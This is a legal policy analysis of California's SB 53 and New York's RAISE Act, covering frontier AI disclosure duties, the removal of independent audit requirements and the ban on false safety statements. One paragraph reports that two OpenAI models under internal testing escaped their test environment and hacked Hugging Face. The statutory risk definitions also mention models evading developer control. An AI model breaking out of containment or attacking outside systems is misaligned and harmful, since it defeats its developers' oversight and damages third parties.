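# Can Liability for False Statements Replace Independent Audits? Safety Claims under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

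## What the two laws require developers to say, and what nobody has to check

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) apply to the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish and follow a document describing how they manage the risk that one of their models contributes to a disaster, and they must report on each new model they release. The state attorney general can sue a developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about any of this. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to check the statements. Earlier drafts of both bills required independent audits, and people still disagree about whether the threat of a lawsuit can replace an audit.

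Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DWT's alert, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it soon afterwards. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of its definitions and duties nearly word for word from the California law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only the California law is in force.

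### Who has to comply

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train such a model. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a comparison by the law firm MoFo, notes that the New York law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such express limit.

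Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that anyone could have found in a similar form elsewhere. Neither law covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time, however many people it harms in total.

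A model under the computing line needs no transparency report, however capable it is. Outsiders already have to take a company's word for which models fall under the line, even though it looks like the most objective part of the scheme. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is roughly the figure that the statutes count.

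Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss strong models, and that since June the company has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Big laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, according to the same report. California's legislators seem to have foreseen some of this. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

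### What they must publish and file

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website. It must cover ten matters. Four concern risk: how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what protections it applies, how it reviews those thresholds and protections before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of that in-house use. Three others are the company's internal governance, its response to safety incidents, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The framework must also cover how the company uses outside standards, how it uses third-party assessors, and how it revises the framework.

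Each company decides what its framework says on each matter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis of the final bill by staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The law makes reporting mandatory, but leaving the content to companies seems at odds with the legislature's own finding in the statute that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A company must review its framework at least once a year and can rewrite it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

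New York's wording is a little stricter. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten matters, while New York's "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. MoFo calls the two framework duties identical, but only the lists of matters are. A company could satisfy "approaches" with a page of intentions, whereas "handles" and "in detail" suggest it must describe what it actually does. Detail also helps a prosecutor, because a specific statement can turn out to be false in a way that a vague one can't, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the statement is true.

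A developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release. A smaller frontier developer's report covers basic product information, namely the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that laboratories already publish with a new model. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but expressly does not require them to.

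Developers must publish the report only when they release a model, so they don't have to publish anything about a model they use only internally. Instead, both laws require large frontier developers to send the state a confidential summary every three months of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York. A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, while a New York developer needs the office to agree. Neither law specifies how often or how thoroughly developers must assess these risks.

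These summaries are exempt from public-records law in both states. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public, but the September 2025 amendments removed them from public view. It is also unclear how closely anyone will read the summaries. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but has no such requirement for the summaries. New York's office must at least consider passing them to the attorney general.

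Models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

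Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions or read the hidden text.

### Where outsiders come in

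Two of these duties involve third parties. The framework must describe how the company approaches (or handles) "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and the transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. On a plain reading, a company that used none can comply by writing "none". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill the same way, saying that developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. The verification gap, the difference between what a developer must claim in public and what anyone outside must check, is therefore visible in the statutes themselves.

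The laws can make outside checks binding in one way. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework says an independent laboratory will test every new model, the developer must have that testing done or face a penalty. But the company decides whether to include this commitment, and it can remove it later if it explains why within 30 days. New York's office can also make rules, a power that California's law does not match, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That wording easily covers more paperwork, but it is much less clear that it covers inspections.

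*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 more generously, as an approach that trusts companies to design their own practices and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The second half of that description is hard to find in the law's text. SB 53 gives the state incident reports and confidential summaries, protects employees who come forward, and lets the attorney general go to court. These provisions may bring bad news to the government, but none gives officials the power to enter a laboratory, test a model or call for its records as a matter of routine. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

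Their title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier, broader bill. That report, too, went further than the statute. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its conclusion that independent verification is necessary to validate the industry's claims.

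Some companies voluntarily invite outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by acknowledging that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories. It describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this arrangement or would stop Anthropic from ending it.

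### Truth, compliance and adequacy

Checking a safety claim can mean several things. Suppose a company writes that outside experts spent two weeks attacking its new model before release. An outsider could check whether that is true. They could also check whether the company followed its framework, which may require such testing to finish before executives approve the launch. Or they could assess whether the framework is any good, since two weeks may be far too short to find the problems that matter.

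A false statement about the facts can break the false-statement ban, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. But almost nothing in the laws requires the framework to be adequate. A company could set a weak threshold, describe it honestly, apply it faithfully and fully comply, as long as its framework covered the ten matters.

Outside checks also come in two main kinds, which people often confuse. One is the compliance audit, which examines the company. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and tests internal controls to find out whether the evaluation took place on the stated date and whether the right people signed off. California has since adopted a similar definition in two laws of September 2026, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)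 paraphrases the definition of a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives the model tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or breaking into a test network, and measures how well it does them.

An audit is therefore suited to checking compliance and claims about what the company did, while an evaluation is suited to checking claims about what the model can do. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still not know whether those tests could detect danger. Evaluators help more with adequacy, because a second, harder test may show that the company's own test was too easy. Someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither law sets a standard for that.

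### One claim, from laboratory to website

Take an invented sentence of the kind that these laws produce: "We tested this model for biological-weapons assistance and found it below our threshold."

The company first sets a threshold, perhaps a year before the model exists. It decides that a model becomes dangerous when the model helps a novice plan an attack substantially better than an internet search would, and it picks a test score that counts as "substantially" better. It publishes the threshold in its framework, possibly with the details redacted. No one outside the company has to agree that the threshold is in the right place.

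Next the company chooses the test. It might use a set of written questions or run a trial in which volunteers try to plan laboratory work with and without the model. The two methods can give quite different results. The company also chooses which version of the model to test. A half-trained version may score lower than the finished one, and a version with its refusals switched on may score low only because it declines to answer. Finally, the company decides how much effort to put into testing. Skilled testers who spend weeks on prompts and tools can find abilities that a quick run misses. The published summary may omit these choices, and no outsider has to see the test.

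Developers store the test results on their own computers. Apart from the five-year rule for redacted text, neither law requires developers to keep their raw test records.

Suppose the model scores just below the threshold, within the margin of error, and two of the company's biologists think it should count as above. A review committee hears their case and decides that it is below. The framework must describe this kind of review, but the company can keep the score, the margin of error and the disagreement private. In California, an employee whose job is to assess such risks has legal protection when reporting the matter to the attorney general, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

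A staff member then summarizes the work in the one sentence, which goes into the system card next to a statement of how far third-party evaluators were involved. That statement may be "not for this assessment". The developer posts the card on its website on release day, and no agency has to approve it or compare it with the evidence.

Outsiders can run their own tests only after the release, and they get the finished product with its safeguards on, which may not be the version the company scored. If their results look worse than the company's, they can publish them or write to the attorney general, who would then have to find out what happened in the laboratory from whatever records the company had kept.

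## How the audit requirements were written and then removed

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required an outside auditor to examine those records every year, whether or not anyone had complained. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, later wrote SB 53. Within a year of the veto, legislators in both California and New York had put an audit requirement into a new bill and then removed it. Without the audits, the bills relied more on the ban on false statements to keep safety claims accurate.

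### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Developers of these models would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The final text in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) would have required the auditor to check whether the developer had met all of its safety duties under the bill.

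Those duties went well beyond following a published plan. A developer had to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight. It also had to be able to shut the model down, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor checking these duties could hardly have avoided judging whether the company's precautions were good enough, a judgment that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave to the company.

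The bill also required the documents that an auditor would need. The company had to write its safety protocol (the equivalent of today's frontier AI framework) in enough detail for a third party to tell easily whether the company had followed it. It also had to record its test results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests, and keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

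The auditor's report had to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, list any failures, and recommend fixes. It also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign it. The developer would publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general, who could ask for the full report. The bill exempted the full report from public-records law, so the public would have seen only the redacted copy. A state agency had until 1 January 2027 to write binding rules on auditors' independence and integrity, a year after the first audits would have started.

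If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A company that skipped its audit without causing such harm or posing such a threat risked a court order but not these penalties.

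SB 1047 did little about false statements. It banned false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol only where they already broke another state law. It relied more on requiring the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general every year. The signer had to explain how they had verified compliance and name any third parties they had relied on.

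The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July staff analysis, quotes Newsom's reasons for the veto. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions even if no one was using the system in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

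None of these objections is about audits. Newsom had criticized the focus on the biggest developers, but SB 53 kept that focus and dropped the audit requirement. Business groups opposing SB 53 noticed this focus and quoted his veto message to Wiener.

### What the expert report recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, came out in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. The report did not endorse any particular bill, but it adopted the principle "trust but verify". The committee's July analysis reproduces much of the report's argument for verification.

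The argument starts from the fact that a company can disclose only what it knows. The report says that developers alone don't understand the technology or its risks well enough. Outsiders can supply some of the missing knowledge. Thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs. Their backgrounds are also more varied, so they are likely to spot different problems, and they don't depend on the developer for money.

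The report cited the energy industry, whose internal documents predicted serious harm from its products, as a cautionary example. It argued that stronger outside assessment could have given policymakers solid evidence in time to limit the damage. It also argued that AI companies would benefit from such assessment. A company with verified safety practices might face less legal risk, and companies might start to compete on safety if everyone could see which ones were neglecting it.

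Most of this is an argument for model evaluations. Thousands of volunteers can probe a released model but can't read a company's internal records. The report also distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", and described as valuable those assessors who have no "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has that entanglement. So the report strongly supports outside checks in general, but gives rather less support to the kind of audit that California's legislators then proposed.

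Members of the public who commented on a draft in March 2025 said that third-party evaluation was an immature field without agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the systems they were supposed to assess.

### SB 53 gains an audit clause

Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 on 8 July 2025, a few weeks after the report came out. That version did not require audits. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add an audit requirement. The new text appeared the next day, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill's actions, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

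In its July analysis, the committee compared a company that assesses itself to a student grading their own exam. It accepted that there were too few qualified auditors and delayed the requirement until 2030 to let the market grow. It also argued that the state should help create this market, because ordinary demand might not. This argument has some merit, since few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them. But the delay also meant that every model released before 2029 would probably be obsolete by the first audit.

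From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have had to list any parts of the protocol that were too unclear to assess. This second requirement was useful because a company can protect itself from a charge of noncompliance by writing its protocol vaguely.

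The auditor would have had access to everything the company produced to comply with the law, plus anything else reasonably necessary. The audit team needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. The company would keep the full report for five years, and within 30 days the auditor would send the attorney general a "high-level summary", which the public could not request. The attorney general would include anonymized information from these summaries in a yearly report. An auditor who broke the law risked a penalty of up to $10,000, far less than a large AI company could pay for an audit.

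This audit was much narrower than SB 1047's. It covered whether the company kept its own promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. The analysis describes it more generously, as part of an effort to build an auditing industry that could also evaluate whether companies were using appropriate methods, but the clause did not require auditors to do that.

The July text also banned false statements. A large developer could not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own protocol. The ban had no exception for honest mistakes, but they carried lower penalties. The maximum was $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, and a company could avoid the penalty for its first one by fixing it within 30 days. The maximum rose to $100,000 if the violation either was knowing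 or created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A knowing violation that created such a risk carried a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $10 million if repeated.

In July, the bill had a strict rule against false statements, with light penalties for innocent ones. It would also eventually have required auditors, who might have found false statements.

### The audits come out

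The audit requirement stayed in SB 53 for about six weeks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a news report from early September 2025, said that legislators had removed it in amendments the previous Friday, 29 August. That day, the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that cost the state money, passed SB 53 "as amended" by 11 votes to 1. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the version printed on 2 September, fits this date, since it repeats the July list of additions to the bill almost word for word but omits the audits.

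The Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on 5 September, a week after the audit requirements were removed. The changes were extensive enough to send the bill back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September. The committee's new analysis listed all the changes since July together, which can make it look as if the audit requirements were removed in the same final deal as the rest.

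The record does not identify exactly who wanted the audits removed. The September analysis says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", but not who objected to the audits. At the hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked on the floor amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also said the latest changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither mentioned audits, and both were talking about the later amendments.

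The opponents' July letters don't show why the audits were deleted, because they responded to the 8 July version, which had none. Transformer reports that companies lobbied mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, and complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On 11 August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed up to the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let OpenAI avoid most of the bill, including the audits, but it wasn't a request to delete them. Industry pressure is the most likely explanation for the deletion, but no public document links the deletion to a particular company or official.

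Some of the other changes are easier to trace. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the false-statement ban had no intent standard and asked to add the word "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". The final bill instead exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This gave the coalition less than it wanted, because a sincere but careless false statement can still break the law.

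The same coalition wanted transparency reports to contain only a high-level summary of a company's evaluations and of any third-party involvement, and it largely succeeded. The July text required a company that used outside assessors to disclose how much access they had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public or the government. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It also dropped a duty to describe how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments.

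The coalition also objected that the July bill's whistleblower rules counted contractors as employees, though it suggested another term that would still have covered them. The final bill left contractors out altogether. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that outside testers and auditors therefore have no protection under SB 53 if they report a problem. This gap matters more without mandatory audits, because the contractors a company chooses to bring in are often the only outsiders who see the evidence.

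Moving the internal-use assessments out of public view in September didn't satisfy the business groups. They called the three-month schedule for the confidential summaries unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments might get hold of them.

The final bill replaced the tiered penalties with a single ceiling of $1 million per violation and tied the amount to severity. This lowered the maximum for the worst conduct from $10 million, which had applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For a knowing lie that endangered nobody, the maximum rose from $100,000 to $1 million. The bill also removed the 30-day chance to fix a first minor violation, and the business coalition complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million.

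The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also widened, from developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue in the July version to every frontier developer in the final one. However, only large developers, now defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have a framework that they could make false statements about.

Anthropic supported the resulting version of SB 53. Its letter of support, which the September analysis reprints, said that the bill carries out "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements. Transformer called the bill more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Transformer is right about the wording, since disclosure gives outsiders something to verify but someone still has to verify it. The committee's staff seem to have agreed, since they noted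 that the deleted audits had matched the expert report's emphasis on independent evaluation.

The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a month after the Appropriations Committee vote.

### New York drops its audits earlier

Legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing the bill in June 2025. Some law firms' summaries give this timing, while others date the removal to the governor's rewrite the following winter. The bill's successive texts confirm the earlier date. New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time legislators amend it. The A version of the RAISE Act (S6953 in the Senate and A6453 in the Assembly) required independent audits of compliance, but the B version, which both houses passed, did not.

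California's legislative staff seem to have confused the two versions of the RAISE Act. The committee's July analysis called third-party audits "arguably the most significant difference" between RAISE and SB 53, and cited New York's passage of the bill as a reason to add audits in California. But the analysis linked to the A version, so it relied partly on an audit requirement that New York's legislators had removed before passing the bill.

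The B version still contained much of what an auditor would have needed. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, as under SB 1047. State officials could ask to see the safety protocol with almost no redactions. A developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also banned a large developer from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the bill required. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047's percentages give for a model costing $100 million.

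Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace most of its text. New York makes such changes through a second law, called a chapter amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The Act she signed in December had no audit clause. The amendment removed the duty to keep replicable test records and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and it cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced New York's ban on false statements with California's. The attorney general no longer has to show that a company knew its statement was false, but the company can now rely on the good-faith exception.

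The table compares the main versions of the three bills.

| Version | Audit duty | Audits start | False-statement ban | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Annual audit of all the developer's safety duties | 1 January 2026 | "False or materially misleading statements" about the safety protocol, if they already break another state law | 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for a repeat |
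| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | None | n/a | "Materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management | Not yet specified |
| SB 53, 17 July 2025 | Annual audit of compliance with the developer's own protocol | 1 January 2030 | Same, plus statements about following the protocol | $1 million; $10 million for a repeat |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | None | n/a | Same, with the framework in place of the protocol, except statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances | $1 million |
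| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | None (the earlier A version had one) | n/a | Knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about required documents | $10 million; $30 million for a repeat |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten in March 2026 | None | n/a | Same as the signed SB 53 | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |

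## What the ban on false or misleading safety statements covers

California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026), the transparency section of the RAISE Act, contain the same ban. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its frontier AI framework. The ban has a good-faith exception for any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". No court has interpreted these words yet, so lawyers have to rely on the text and on how judges read similar laws.

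### Who may not say what

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Every frontier developer must also publish basic product information with each new model and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only large frontier developers have duties concerning frameworks and risk summaries.

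The penalty clauses in both laws cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but neither act lets the attorney general fine it. The $500 million threshold for a large developer is based on the previous year's revenue and excludes money from investors, so a new laboratory could spend billions on training and stay under it.

Law firms' summaries differ on which developers face penalties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) applies California's penalties to large developers only. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists New York's penalties among the rules for all frontier developers and describes fines "starting at $1 million". However, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) limits the penalties to large frontier developers and sets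 $1 million as the maximum for a first violation.

California's attorney general might still sue a smaller company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets prosecutors treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. The company would answer that the Legislature chose to spare smaller developers, and no court has decided the question.

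The ban applies to statements made anywhere, including voluntary ones. A company could violate it in an interview, a blog post, a sales pitch or testimony to a legislature. The company might object that the First Amendment protects speech in a public debate more strongly than advertising. Whether that objection would succeed is also undecided.

The laws also don't explain when an employee speaks for the company. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the risk from current models was low. The ban could cover his remark about current models if he was speaking for the company. His 10 percent estimate is mainly a forecast about future systems and would be hard to prove false in court.

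The ban doesn't cover what a company tells the public about its models' effects on children, jobs or elections, or about a rival's models. It also seems not to cover a lie about the biological-weapons risk of a model below the computing threshold, because such a model isn't a "frontier model". By Anthropic's own account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are below the threshold. The second half of the ban might still apply if a company falsely claimed to have followed its framework for such a model. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, which could help a prosecutor in that case, but the RAISE Act has no such requirement.

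### What makes a statement materially false or misleading

Neither law defines "materially". In securities cases, US courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered the fact important. Consumer law is similar. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on applying consumer law to AI, defines conduct as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material.

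But few people who read a system card are buying shares, and many aren't buying anything. A judge would have to decide whose view of importance counts. The findings in SB 53 call for accurate information for "the government and the public", so a plausible standard is whether the truth would have mattered to an official or a citizen trying to judge the danger. Misdating a test by one day wouldn't meet that standard, but claiming two weeks of outside testing when the testers had two days probably would.

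A statement can mislead even if every word of it is true. For example, a company might write that its model scored below the danger threshold on one biology test but leave out two others on which the model scored above it. The ban covers only statements, however, so complete silence doesn't violate it. The US Supreme Court read a similarly worded securities rule the same way in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that the rule prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions.

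The attorney general doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed the statement, or that it caused harm.

### The two conditions of the good-faith exception

The exception applies only to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable. A statement is made in good faith if the speaker believed it, and it is reasonable if a careful company with the same information would have made it. An engineer who sincerely repeats a figure that nobody checked is acting in good faith, but the statement is probably not reasonable.

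Neither law specifies whose belief counts in a company with thousands of employees. The safety team may know that a test went badly while the press office sincerely announces that it went well. The second condition may settle many such cases, because a company will struggle to show that it was reasonable to announce a test result without asking the people who ran the test.

Both conditions seem to apply at the time of the statement. If a company makes a reasonable claim in March and someone discovers in June that it was wrong, the March statement still qualifies. Repeating the claim in July would be a new statement, and the company could no longer say it didn't know about the error. Leaving the old page online is a harder case, which could easily come up because system cards stay online for years.

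In an ordinary civil case, the attorney general would have to prove that, more likely than not, the company made the statement, it was false or misleading, the error was material, and the ban covered the subject. It is less certain who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exception in two ways in the same analysis, as "exempting" certain false statements and as clarifying what a materially false or misleading statement is. If it's an exemption, the company would normally have to prove that it qualifies, but if it's part of the definition, the attorney general might have to prove that the company did not act reasonably and in good faith.

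The exemption reading seems better because, under the statute, the ban "does not apply" to such statements. SB 53 does assign the burden of proof for whistleblower claims. Once a whistleblower shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The law has no comparable provision for false statements.

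Which side has the burden of proof would matter a great deal, because nearly all the evidence about what the company knew is inside the company. Poor records would hurt the company's defense if it has the burden, but help it if the state does.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in either law. New York's legislators also wrote that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action, so a member of the public can't sue a company for breaking it.

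California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws tie the amount to severity, but neither lists what makes a violation severe or sets a minimum. Neither penalty clause mentions an order to correct or withdraw a false statement, so either state's attorney general would probably have to rely on another law as well to get one.

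The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which neither law explains. Suppose a company puts a false sentence in a system card, then repeats it in a blog post and an interview. If each statement is a violation, the most the company could pay is $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. If a court treats them as one continuing falsehood, the most is $1 million in either state. The clauses penalize a developer that "makes a statement", which favors counting each statement separately. In New York, it's also unclear whether the second statement is a "subsequent" violation if no court has yet ruled on the first.

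In the consumer protection case *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual brochures and other communications as separate violations, at $1,250 each. A judge would probably hesitate to count every copy of a system card this way when each could carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

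New York has a second, much smaller penalty for false information. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services, listing their names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in this filing, after notice and a hearing. The office must leave false safety statements, such as a lie about biological weapons, to the attorney general.

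### What the attorney general can demand to see

SB 53 doesn't require inspections, but California's attorney general already has investigative powers. *Government Code section 11181* (Public.law) lets the head of a state department inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and witnesses, and send a company written questions during an investigation.

The attorney general can subpoena documents before filing a case. In the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the attorney general was investigating makers of concrete blocks for possible antitrust violations. He subpoenaed documents covering more than a year from one company, Rocklite, which refused to hand them over. The court held that he didn't need to bring charges first. It quoted a US Supreme Court decision that compared this power to that of a grand jury, which doesn't need to suspect anyone and can investigate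 simply to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

On that reasoning, the attorney general could demand the test records behind a safety claim without a whistleblower or any other sign of a lie. The limits are fairly loose. The department must have authority to investigate the subject, the demand can't be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A corporation can't refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it.

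The company can refuse, however, and make the state go to court, as Rocklite did. In that case, the court threw out the contempt order because the state's papers lacked a legally required notice. A subpoena also can't produce records that don't exist, such as results from a harder test the company never ran. The statute covers "tangible things" as well as documents, but no court has decided whether that would let the attorney general demand an unreleased model and test it.

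New York's attorney general has similar powers under a 1956 statute, Executive Law section 63(12). *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) describes it as broad authority to investigate repeated or persistent fraud and illegality in business. A company can't block a subpoena by arguing that the state must first prove repeated wrongdoing; a New York court rejected that argument in *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens, Inc. v. Lefkowitz*.

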